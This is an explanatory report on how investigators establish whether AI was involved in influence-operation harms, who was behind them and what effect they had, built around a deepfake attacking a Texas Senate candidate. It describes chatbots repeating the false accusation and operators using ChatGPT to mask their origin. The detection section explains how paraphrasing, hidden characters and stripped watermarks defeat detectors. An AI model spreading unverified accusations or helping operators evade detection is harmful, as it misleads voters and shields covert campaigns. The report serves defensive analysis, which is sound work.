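# Attributing harm to AI after an incident: why the evidence stays contested

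## What has to be established after an incident

Attributing harm to AI means working out whether an AI system contributed to the harm and how much of it the system caused. An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, or allegedly did. Incidents range from fake election videos to suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. Governments, courts, companies and private researchers often disagree about attribution, partly because they hold different records and partly because they use the word for different questions. A fake video from the 2026 midterm elections in the United States shows how those questions differ.

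### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man calling himself Zyon Lewis accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio. Talarico did teach English and language arts at the school from 2011 to 2013, and a real Zyon Lewis was his pupil. The next day, in a telephone interview for Lead Stories' fact-check *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), the real Lewis said, "I've looked at it, and it's not me." He said Talarico had been a great teacher and had never mistreated him. He thought someone had made the fake using pictures and posts from his Facebook page.

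The account was a month old and had few followers. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), 15 accounts reshared the post immediately; Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, flagged them as bots. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Alethea, a threat intelligence company, counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours, and *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, gave a figure of more than 1.3 million views by election day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported the first-day figure as more than 850,000 people, which is a larger claim, since one person can account for several views and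 automated accounts for others. Neither view count measures how many viewers could vote in Texas.

Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, tied the videos to Russia within a day. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported that Graphika had high confidence that Storm-1516 made the videos and judged them very likely to be deepfakes. Storm-1516 is the researchers' name for a Russian network that stages false testimony and spreads it through influencers' accounts.

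The published case for attribution rested mostly on links to earlier activity. Graphika had already linked the accounts that pushed the post to Storm-1516, according to 洪 (2026), in *干擾美國期中選舉 俄羅斯特工植入深偽影像*, a Taiwanese summary of an analysis from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The network had also used a similar plot before. In October 2024 it circulated a false accusation from a supposed former student of Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Official confirmation was weaker. Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, recounted that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, named Talarico as a target after a classified briefing. But on the eve of the election Shalev could find no statement from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the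 federal cybersecurity agency that named Russia.

AI tools also helped spread the claim. On the morning after the post, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several of them whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, which cited sources that did not mention the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes this to a "data void", the period before a search tool can find an authoritative rebuttal of a new claim. It leaves open whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or merely benefited from them. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports an earlier test, from August, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, while the summaries above search results did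 worse. That result fits the data-void explanation better than the idea that chatbots generally tend to repeat propaganda.

Talarico won on November 3, and his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, conceded. Talarico is the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*).

### Four claims

The statement that Russia used AI to interfere in the Texas election combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

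AI involvement is the claim that an AI system produced or carried out some part of the incident. For the Talarico videos, the evidence is good and comes from people who examined the footage. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged the video likely AI-generated, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Lead Stories noted lip movements that did not match the sound, and ran both videos through a commercial detector, which returned scores of 99.1 and 99.8 percent. Lewis's denial proves that the videos were false, but it would be just as true if someone had filmed a lookalike. It is still unclear which part AI did. Linvill describes Storm-1516 as habitually filming real actors and swapping their faces, which is a different process from generating a whole person, though either would count as AI involvement.

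Actor attribution is the claim that a particular person, group or state was behind the incident. The evidence is also good here, at least for identifying the network, Storm-1516. Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, reached the same conclusion as Graphika, but their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because they rely on the same clues (the history of the accounts, the recycled plot, the way the post spread). In an NPR story that Michigan Public (2024) carried, Linvill called Storm-1516 "IRA 2.0", the successor to the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg outfit that impersonated Americans online in 2016. Shalev writes that researchers link Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence. The two accounts may be compatible. But whether Storm-1516 was behind the incident and whether the Russian state ordered it are separate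 questions, and the evidence on one can be much stronger than on the other.

A finding about who made a video can stand even if the claim that AI was used turns out to be wrong, as happened with the Walz video. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms, the editors note that early reports called the video AI-generated, but later analysis found it was an impersonation made without AI, a "cheap fake".

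The effect of an incident is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Most of the difficulty comes from the second part, the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. In an election, for example, it would be the same race with the same candidates, money and news, but without the video. Investigators can only estimate the counterfactual, usually from similar people or places that the incident did not reach.

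Readers could not learn from the vote count whether the fakes had worked, although Shalev's election-day headline promised that they would find out that night. Talarico's victory is compatible with the video costing him tens of thousands of votes, costing him none, or winning him sympathy, and a narrow defeat would have been just as ambiguous. Other causes were influencing the same voters at the same time. Cobler calls the Senate campaigns the most expensive in the country, and Sellers puts Elon Musk's spending on the race in support of Paxton at nearly $190 million. By March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had released an AI-generated ad with a computer-altered Talarico, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Researchers call such a rival cause a confound when it varies together with the suspected cause, which makes their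 effects hard to separate.

People who track these operations are cautious about claiming that they persuade anyone. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, though he thinks such campaigns can reinforce beliefs people already hold. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, thinks posts in the last days before an election serve mainly to stir anger or fear and so affect turnout. Neither gives an estimate of the effect in Texas. View counts can't provide one either, because they measure at best exposure, meaning that a person came into contact with the content, whether or not they believed it or even paid attention.

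The evidence needed also depends on which effect is in question. The effect on the vote is unknown, but harm to a person's reputation can be established without statistics. There is not much doubt about the harm to Lewis, because strangers attached his name and face to an accusation of child abuse that he never made. Haya Akbik, a former intern of the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown, found her name in a similar video the same month and told the Associated Press, "it's my reputation".

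AI's contribution is the part of the effect that would not have occurred if the same people had acted without AI. Estimating it requires a second counterfactual, in which Storm-1516 still attacks Talarico but uses its earlier methods. People often confuse this with the first counterfactual. The Walz video gives some idea of what would happen without AI. It used the stolen identity of a real former student, needed no AI, and reportedly reached millions. If an impersonator could do that in 2024, AI may have added little to the reach of the 2026 version, however much cheaper or faster it made production. But one earlier case is weak evidence, because a presidential race draws a bigger audience than a Senate race and a video can spread further for reasons unrelated to how it was made.

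Some of the effect attributed to the chatbots' answers would have occurred without AI, since search engines were already returning Kremlin propaganda on thinly covered subjects in the previous decade, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. AI's contribution would be the additional effect, among the people who asked, of getting the answer from a chatbot instead of a page of search results. NewsGuard's test showed that the tools gave the answer, but it did not measure how many voters received it.

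### How doubt compounds

Investigators usually publish a claim with a confidence level (low, moderate or high) that states how sure they are of it. The level applies only to that claim. Graphika had high confidence about who made the videos, which did not support any claim about votes. A confidence level is also different from a probability. In the US intelligence agencies' analytic standards, words such as "very likely" express how probable something is (80 to 95 percent in that case), while the confidence level expresses how good the sources and reasoning behind the judgment are. Private companies need not follow those standards, so the same phrase may mean different things when two organizations use it.

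People who are confident in the early claims tend to carry that confidence over to the later ones, and a small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a government is accused of swinging a foreign election with AI. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each is conditional, meaning it assumes the claims above it are true. For example, 0.85 is the chance that this state was behind the operation if AI was used in it. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the claims are true.

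| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The operation used AI | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| This state was behind it | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| It changed the result | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Without AI it would not have done so | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The joint claim "this state used AI, it changed the result, and AI made the difference" has a probability of only about 0.08, even though most newspapers would report as fact that the operation used AI and that this state ran it. Better forensic work would add little, since certainty about both of those findings would raise the joint probability only to 0.10. Evidence about the effect would matter much more. Raising the probability that the operation changed the result from 0.20 to 0.60, with the others unchanged, would bring the joint probability to about 0.24.

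The low total does not clear the accused state, because the chance that it ran the operation with AI is still 0.81. Citing the 0.08 to dismiss the whole affair is the same mistake as citing the 0.95 to prove that the election was stolen. The claim in the third row is also hard to satisfy, since changing the result of an election takes more than changing some votes. A claim that the operation swayed at least a few thousand people would have a higher probability, and in a race with a wide margin it could be true without any change in the winner.

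### What each decision requires

Who has to act determines which of the claims matters and which standard of proof applies. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a claim as established.

Sanctions depend on actor attribution. Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in 2018, allowed the US government to sanction foreigners for covert or deceptive acts that had the purpose *or* the effect of influencing an American election. Under such wording an attempt is enough, and the order did not require that the attempt involve AI. The evidence may be classified, and no jury has to weigh it. But a mistaken attribution punishes the wrong party and may invite retaliation.

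A court deciding whether an election can stand must judge the operation's effect, or at least how seriously it compromised the vote, within days or weeks. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on such grounds in December 2024. Countries differ on how much a challenger has to prove.

AI's contribution matters most for liability. A person who sues an AI company in an American civil court generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and the usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without it. Common-law courts apply the more-likely-than-not standard to each element of a claim separately, so a plaintiff can win on several elements at 0.6 each even though their joint probability is below one half. The invented case would fail whether its elements were judged separately or jointly, because its third claim has a probability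 of only 0.20. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case against a named individual beyond reasonable doubt, and evidence that points to a network of accounts is not enough by itself.

Safety fixes need the least evidence. X suspended the account that posted the Talarico videos by late the next day for breaking the platform's rules, without needing an estimate of lost votes. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbot safeguards for the midterms, and NewsGuard's test was reason enough to look for the gap in them, whoever had made the video and whether or not it moved any voters. Adding a caution to thinly sourced answers does little harm if it turns out to have been unnecessary. With fourteen days between the video and the close of voting, a company that waited for proof of the effect would have acted after the election, if at all.

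## Establishing that AI was used

Whether AI was used can remain uncertain, although this may look like the easiest of the four claims to prove because anyone can inspect the post or the video. Investigators can examine the content by eye or with software, or look for a mark or signed record that the generating tool attached to the file. The company that runs the AI model can also search its records for the prompts behind a post. For the Talarico videos, investigators relied on examining the content, and thirteen days after the post the Council on Foreign Relations article still called the footage only "likely" AI-generated.

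### Examining the content

Detection software gives each item a score, and whoever runs it must choose a threshold above which an item counts as AI-made. Many text detectors use a language model to compute how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. The simplest of these, the log-likelihood detector, averages that predictability, while Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. To set the threshold, testers run the detector on text they know people wrote and find the score that only, say, 1 percent of it exceeds. That 1 percent is the false-positive rate, the share of human text the detector wrongly flags, and it holds only for text similar to the test sample.

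Short posts are one case where AI-text detection is unreliable. *How Short Is Too Short* (2026) tested three detectors on three collections of text and the output of two models. With the threshold set to give a 5 percent false-positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (word pieces, roughly 150 English words), Binoculars wrongly flagged 29 percent of human passages that were 10 tokens long. The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1 percent, below the target rate. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false-positive rate back to 5 percent, but no detector caught 80 percent of the AI text at any length up to 200 tokens.

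Editing AI-generated text is the usual way to get it past a detector. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) took text from DeepSeek, paraphrased it in a mode meant to sound human, and ran it through three detectors. Copyleaks scored 71 percent, QuillBot 58 and GPTZero 52. With only 49 samples, the gap between QuillBot and GPTZero means little.

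Fewer people ask what editing does to human text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to a 1 percent false-positive rate and then altered the human documents. Paraphrasing raised the rate to 14 percent for Binoculars and to as much as 20 percent for another detector. Inserting zero-width characters, which nobody can see on a screen, raised it to 62 percent for Binoculars and 98 percent for the log-likelihood detector. Misspellings and swapped synonyms changed almost nothing. So someone who pastes in text with hidden characters, or tidies a post with a paraphrasing tool, may end up on a list of suspected bots. (If the paraphrasing tool is itself an AI model, it is debatable whether that flag is wrong.)

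Detection also depends on the subject of the text. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector built for social media on posts about disasters. It flagged 39.0 percent of the AI posts and 37.8 percent of the human posts as AI, which is hardly better than guessing. The study also used two language models as judges, and one of them, Llama, flagged human posts more often than AI posts.

Detectors can do much better on long prose of a familiar kind. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays that predated ChatGPT, so any flag was a false alarm. Both labeled very few of the essays "AI". GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident results. They could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants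 used AI. Investigators of an influence operation could likewise first test a detector on posts from before late 2022 about the same subject on the same platform.

Compression is the main problem for video and audio. Platforms re-encode what users upload, so an investigator who downloads a clip is usually examining a degraded copy. Researchers mostly report a detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real item. An AUC of 100 percent is perfect, and 50 percent is no better than chance. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on fully synthetic videos of people. Under heavy compression, their average AUC fell from 68.4 to 45.4 percent on one set of videos, from 63.0 to 50.5 on another, and from 68.9 to 61.1 on a third. The strongest detectors lost the most on the first set, 25 to 40 points, because they depend on fine traces that compression removes.

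Detection fell less in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which tested face swaps and other manipulated faces. Across whole videos, it fell by 2.2 percent under moderate compression and 7.5 percent under stronger compression. That test is closer to Storm-1516's usual face swaps. *DF26* (2026) was designed for the newer problem of public speakers generated from scratch, and it includes output from seven current systems, including Google's Veo 3.1.

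Compression can also produce false alarms. As *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) increased the compression of fake images, one detector got worse and two others appeared to improve because they had started to score every compressed image as fake. Those two would presumably have flagged a compressed photograph of a real event too. For audio, *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that most detectors lost much of their accuracy on compressed recordings that still sounded good to listeners.

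Deepfake detectors perform worse on material in circulation than in the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, on which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. This is a reason to be careful with the near-perfect scores that Lead Stories obtained for the Talarico videos. Such a score would be the probability that the video is fake only if the vendor had checked the software's scores against many similar clips, compressed in the same way.

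Human examiners can notice things that no detector looks for, especially signs of carelessness. EEAS (2026), the yearly threat report of the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, describes a dozen websites with links to Chinese state media that had image-generation prompts in their icons' file names and AI error messages on their pages. Such traces are close to proof that AI was used, but only careless operators leave them. The report also says that average viewers could easily tell that Storm-1516's AI videos from 2025 were inauthentic, but this can only describe the videos that somebody noticed.

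### What a flag is worth

Most of a good detector's flags can be wrong when most of the material it scans is human-made. Suppose an investigator runs a detector over 10,000 posts, of which 5 percent are AI-made. The detector catches 90 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It returns 450 correct flags (90 percent of 500) and 475 false alarms (5 percent of 9,500). Fewer than half of its flags are right, even though it classified almost 95 percent of the posts correctly. How many of the flags are right depends heavily on the false-positive rate and on the base rate, which is the share of posts that are AI-made.

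| AI-made posts in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 500 | 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The 20 percent row matches the worst result for paraphrased human text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, assuming the detector's catch rate stayed the same.

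A flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds were 1 to 19 before the flag, so they are 18 to 19 after it. With the rates that *CrisisFake* measured on disaster posts, the multiplier is 39.0 / 37.8, or 1.03, and the flag is practically worthless. A flag from a second detector with the original 0.90 and 0.05 rates would raise the odds to 324 to 19 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Such mistakes are rarely independent, since many detectors measure much the same thing and misclassify the same texts.

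A flag is stronger evidence when there was already good reason for suspicion. The real Zyon Lewis had disowned the Talarico videos that Lead Stories checked, so the odds that they were made with AI were already far higher than 1 to 19.

Unreliable flags can still give a usable estimate for a whole collection if the error rates used to correct them are accurate. The true share of AI posts equals the flagged share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the correct 5 percent. But an analyst who trusted a benchmark and assumed a 1 percent false-positive rate would get 9.3 percent, nearly double the true share. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), detectors set to a 1 percent false-positive rate on benchmark text had higher rates on real web pages. The false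 alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Some tools attach a record of origin, called provenance data, to each file they make, so an investigator does not have to judge from the content whether AI was used. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, the tool records what made the file and when, computes a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which will no longer match if someone has altered the contents. But anyone can also delete the record, screenshots do not carry it over, and many platforms have dropped it on upload. The resulting file looks like the many others that never had a record.

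A watermark is embedded in the content itself, for example as a faint pattern across the pixels of an image. In one published design for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model picks words from the "green" half more often. A human writer who doesn't know the key will pick green words about half the time. In a 200-word passage that means about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 140 is more than five standard deviations too high and practically rules out chance. In a 20-word post the same proportion is 14 green words, which a human writer would reach by chance about 6 percent of the time. Checking for the watermark requires the key or a tool from whoever holds it, and rewriting the text gradually removes the signal.

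A mark is strong evidence that the tool in question handled the file, though lightly retouching a real photograph with an AI editor can also add one. The absence of a mark is very little evidence either way, because an operator who wants to hide will choose a tool that adds none or strip the mark afterwards. Asking a chatbot is not enough either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had made themselves.

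### Matching posts to provider records

A company that runs an AI model can look up what its users asked for. Its investigators start with a suspicious account or a tip, such as the lead from Meta that OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) reports for one operation of Chinese origin. They then read the prompts and outputs and search social media for the same text or images. A long post that matches an output word for word leaves little doubt that AI was involved, even if an AI detector would have missed it.

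OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) shows how much this can add. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. An outsider could have discovered that the institute was not what it seemed, but only from clues that had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One text mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", a phrase that makes sense only as a literal translation of the Slavic word for "traffic light".

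OpenAI could see that the users wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, because the company does not allow access from Russia. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hints that they were Russian. OpenAI then found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. It could also connect the institute to activity that looked separate from outside. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and kept asking for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. Another wrote German posts for one of the channels, "Lahme Ente" (lame duck).

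OpenAI's models had not generated the articles and country reports on the website, and the company could only infer from the odd wording that some had been machine-translated. Real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

A provider's denial that its model was used also doesn't rule out the use of another company's model. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes another Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to write scripts in Russian, split them into two-sentence pieces, and turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. The videos appeared on YouTube and TikTok, some with an AI newsreader, but OpenAI could not confirm which company's service had produced them. One French caption had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests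 that someone transcribed the caption from the audio. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly combine several models, so each provider has only part of the record.

Provider records can also reveal AI use that left no trace in public. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that operated behind a fake research center. The accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Much of what the center published seems to have been original work by local staff who did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Even a perfect AI detector would have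 found little in those publications, although the operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Knowing that the campaign used AI therefore does not establish how much of it depended on AI.

Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for all this, since the prompts and account details stay private. The company can search only as far back as it has kept its logs.

Investigators can't rely on the developer's records when an operator runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machine. The operator needs no account, and the prompts and outputs stay on that machine. Whoever controls the software can also switch off a watermark that the software adds. Some operators rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which may have records, but an investigator would first have to work out which company it was. Otherwise, investigators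 have only the content itself, which detectors can misclassify, and occasional lucky finds such as a prompt left in a file name, a leak or a seized computer. The operations that AI companies expose are therefore a skewed sample, because they include only operators who used a provider that was looking for misuse.

### Counting AI use across many operations

The European External Action Service found that 147 of the 540 foreign influence incidents it recorded in 2025 (27 percent) involved AI, up from 41 incidents in 2024. The meaning of that percentage depends on how the analysts arrived at it.

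The 540 incidents are those the service's analysts detected and documented, partly from public research. EEAS says its data are not representative and that its monitoring does not cover every region or language. X accounted for 88 percent of the pieces of content it recorded, partly because X gives easier access to data than most other large platforms. The 27 percent are incidents that involved using AI tools to produce or distribute content. As the report describes it, this category includes cloned voices, machine-written articles, and AI-drawn logos and cartoons, and each incident counts once, no matter how much of it AI made.

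The figure shows that AI use is now routine among the Russian and Chinese networks the service follows, since analysts found evidence of it in well over a hundred separate cases. It does not show that a quarter of all influence operations use AI, or that AI made a quarter of the content. Analysts miss AI text that reads well and AI used behind the scenes, as in the Latin American campaign, but they may also count ordinary automation as AI. With Paperwall, a Chinese network of fake news sites, the service saw signs of automated translation but no clear evidence that a language model had done it, so a case like that could be counted or left out. The count is probably too low, because hidden use is so hard to detect, but nobody has measured by how much.

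The rise from 41 to 147 is harder to interpret than the share. Some of it surely reflects greater use of AI. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika study of seven well-documented operations, also concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, though the quality stayed low. But analysts also find more traces of AI when they know what to look for, and the service does not separate that effect from growth in use. In the foreword to its report, the EU's foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas writes that AI use in these incidents "has increased exponentially", which two yearly counts cannot establish.

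The numbers also change as other bodies repeat them. In March 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine wrote in *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) that the report had recorded 540 incidents "involving artificial intelligence". That figure was the report's total for all incidents, nearly four times its count of those involving AI.

Databases of AI incidents have a related weakness, because an entry may add no evidence to the report it draws on. *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is based on an article about OpenAI's findings on the Burke Institute campaign. According to the entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, the operation "involved AI-generated social media posts and manipulated academic content". A reader could easily conclude that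 ChatGPT had also written the academic articles, but the operators had mostly copied them.

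## Identifying who was behind it

Investigators can use provider records to trace a post to the account that produced it, but they then have to work out who used the account and for whom. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), a study of how people trace computer break-ins, divides this work into layers. At the technical layer, investigators ask how the intruder got in, which they may be able to answer from logs and code. At the operational layer, they ask how the attacker organized the campaign, and at the strategic layer, who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows with each layer because the answers depend less on forensic traces and more on judgment.

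### The attribution framework

For influence operations, many analysts use the Information Influence Attribution Framework, which Pamment and Smith (2022) set out in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*. It sorts evidence by kind and by source. Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces, behavioral evidence concerns how the operators act, and contextual evidence concerns what they publish, when, and whose interests it serves. Open sources are available to anyone, while companies hold proprietary sources and intelligence agencies hold classified ones. Investigators also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether they should name a culprit.

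| | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website registrations, shared servers | Login addresses, account creation data | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant |
| Behavioral | Posting times, identical text, reposting patterns | Activity in closed groups, tricks to evade a platform's security | Intercepted messages or money trails between operators |
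| Contextual | Themes, language, timing, likely beneficiaries | Resemblance to networks the platform removed earlier | Secret assessments of a government's aims |
| Legal and ethical | Libel risk, danger to the researcher | Users' privacy, commercial interests | Protection of informants, diplomatic strategy |

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) leaves out classified sources, one of the three kinds of source used in attribution. Few investigators have all three, and most public attributions rest on the other two.

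Technical evidence can be very strong. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites that carried the same material under new addresses. They compared registration dates, servers and Google Analytics codes, and counted a site as RT's only if it matched on at least two indicators. Sites with the same Analytics code send their visitor statistics to the same account, which unrelated owners would be unlikely to do.

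Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, tested the framework on this and other Russian cases for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications. Another of their technical examples, the website of the Foundation for Combating Repression, is much weaker. The site was the origin of a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. Its registrant was listed only as a "Private Person", about 1,700 other sites shared its server address, and it used free security certificates that it renewed every 90 days or so. Thousands of harmless low-budget websites have all of these features. Smith and colleagues concede that each feature is common, but still say the combination raises their confidence. The foundation's known link to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research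 Agency, was far better evidence.

Their behavioral example is a false report that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other, which at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried. The news agency RIA Novosti credited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist. But another agency, TASS, had published the story before he posted it, and three other outlets published the same text and picture at the same time. This suggests central coordination, although Marochko could have spoken to TASS first and the three outlets could have used a shared news feed.

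Contextual evidence is easier to find and usually weaker. In a September 2023 video, a woman claiming to be a former Cartier intern accused Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, of a $1.1 million purchase. The story fitted a long-running Russian theme that Ukraine wastes Western aid, but many people with no connection to Russia believe that too. The Italian news site Open found better evidence when it identified the woman as a student from St. Petersburg.

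Classified sources can settle questions that forensic traces leave open. In 1998 the US government discovered intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined forensic data with intercepted signals and informants' reports, and checked old aerial photographs of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, evidence from sources other than the break-ins allowed the investigators to attribute the campaign to the Russian government.

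Legal and ethical considerations can delay or suppress a finding. Britain publicly named two Russian military intelligence officers six months after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal. In April 2020, the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. So a government's silence is poor evidence that it does not know who was responsible.

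Agreement among several published reports can also be misleading. Pamment and Smith examined 59 reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made an attribution of their own. Another 26 cited someone else's, and 10 added evidence to an outside attribution. Researchers often start from a platform's announcement without seeing the data behind it. Graphika, for example, could not independently verify one platform's statement that Russian military intelligence had run a network.

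### Degrees of precision and of state responsibility

Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of precision in public attributions. The least precise gives only the country where the operators worked. The second names an organization they were associated with, such as a foreign military, but leaves open whether they acted on its orders. The third establishes that an organization acted for a government, for instance through a procurement contract. The most precise names the people who did the work and the authority they acted under. Names such as Storm-1516, to which Graphika attributed the Talarico videos, fit none of these exactly because they refer to patterns of activity whose organizers may remain unknown.

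Investigators sometimes have to identify a person before they can identify an organization. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, investigated a user name, "cpyy", that appeared in several coordinated breaches. Registration data connected it to Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats and a building. Hartley located the building in Shanghai. It was the headquarters of a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Rid and Buchanan found this evidence convincing, though they noted that security companies disagree about the value of research on individuals.

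Governments deciding how to respond may care less about the operators' names than about the state's role. Healey (2012) made this argument in *Beyond Attribution* and proposed a ten-stage spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks, which Smith and colleagues applied to influence operations. The first two stages cover states that try to stop attacks from their territory, whether or not they can succeed. These stages are hard to apply to influence operations because spreading a misleading political message is often legal, and a government that suppressed it might violate free speech. The other eight are easier to adapt.

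| Stage | The state's role | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | Knows of the operation and takes no official action | Signs that officials knew |
| State-encouraged | Leaves control to others but encourages them as a matter of policy | Officials repeat or endorse the operation's themes |
| State-shaped | Leaves control to others but gives some support | Informal contacts; themes that change with the official line |
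| State-coordinated | Coordinates outside operators and helps them, often covertly | Contracts, shared information, technical support |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to act on its behalf | Proof of direct command |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials take part without the government's approval | Proof that nobody authorized them |
| State-executed and state-integrated | Controls the operation directly, with its own staff and resources | Proof of government staff, infrastructure and control |

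These distinctions affect how a government can reasonably respond. Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped operation may merit a diplomatic protest, while a state-integrated one would justify sanctions or legal action. Open sources can often support the earlier stages, since officials' speeches are public, but evidence of coordination or orders is more often found in private contracts and messages.

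### The corruption campaign

Smith and colleagues applied the whole framework to one campaign, which spread stories about Ukrainian corruption in the second half of 2023. Ukraine's communications centre and Osavul, a company whose software monitors online media, collected more than 130,000 messages on the subject from social media and news sites. They identified 86 incidents, each with at least six messages on one theme. Recurring claims included that President Zelensky was corrupt and that Ukraine resold Western weapons.

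The technical evidence showed that many of the channels worked together. In a subset of 50 incidents, Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes, which suggests automation or a schedule. Many posts originated in one channel, Politika Strany, before channels posing as local Ukrainian media passed them on. Osavul classified 462 sources as Russian-affiliated and 223 as bots. The authors rated this evidence moderate to high, which is sensibly cautious because fast reposting is a sign of coordination but doesn't identify who is behind it.

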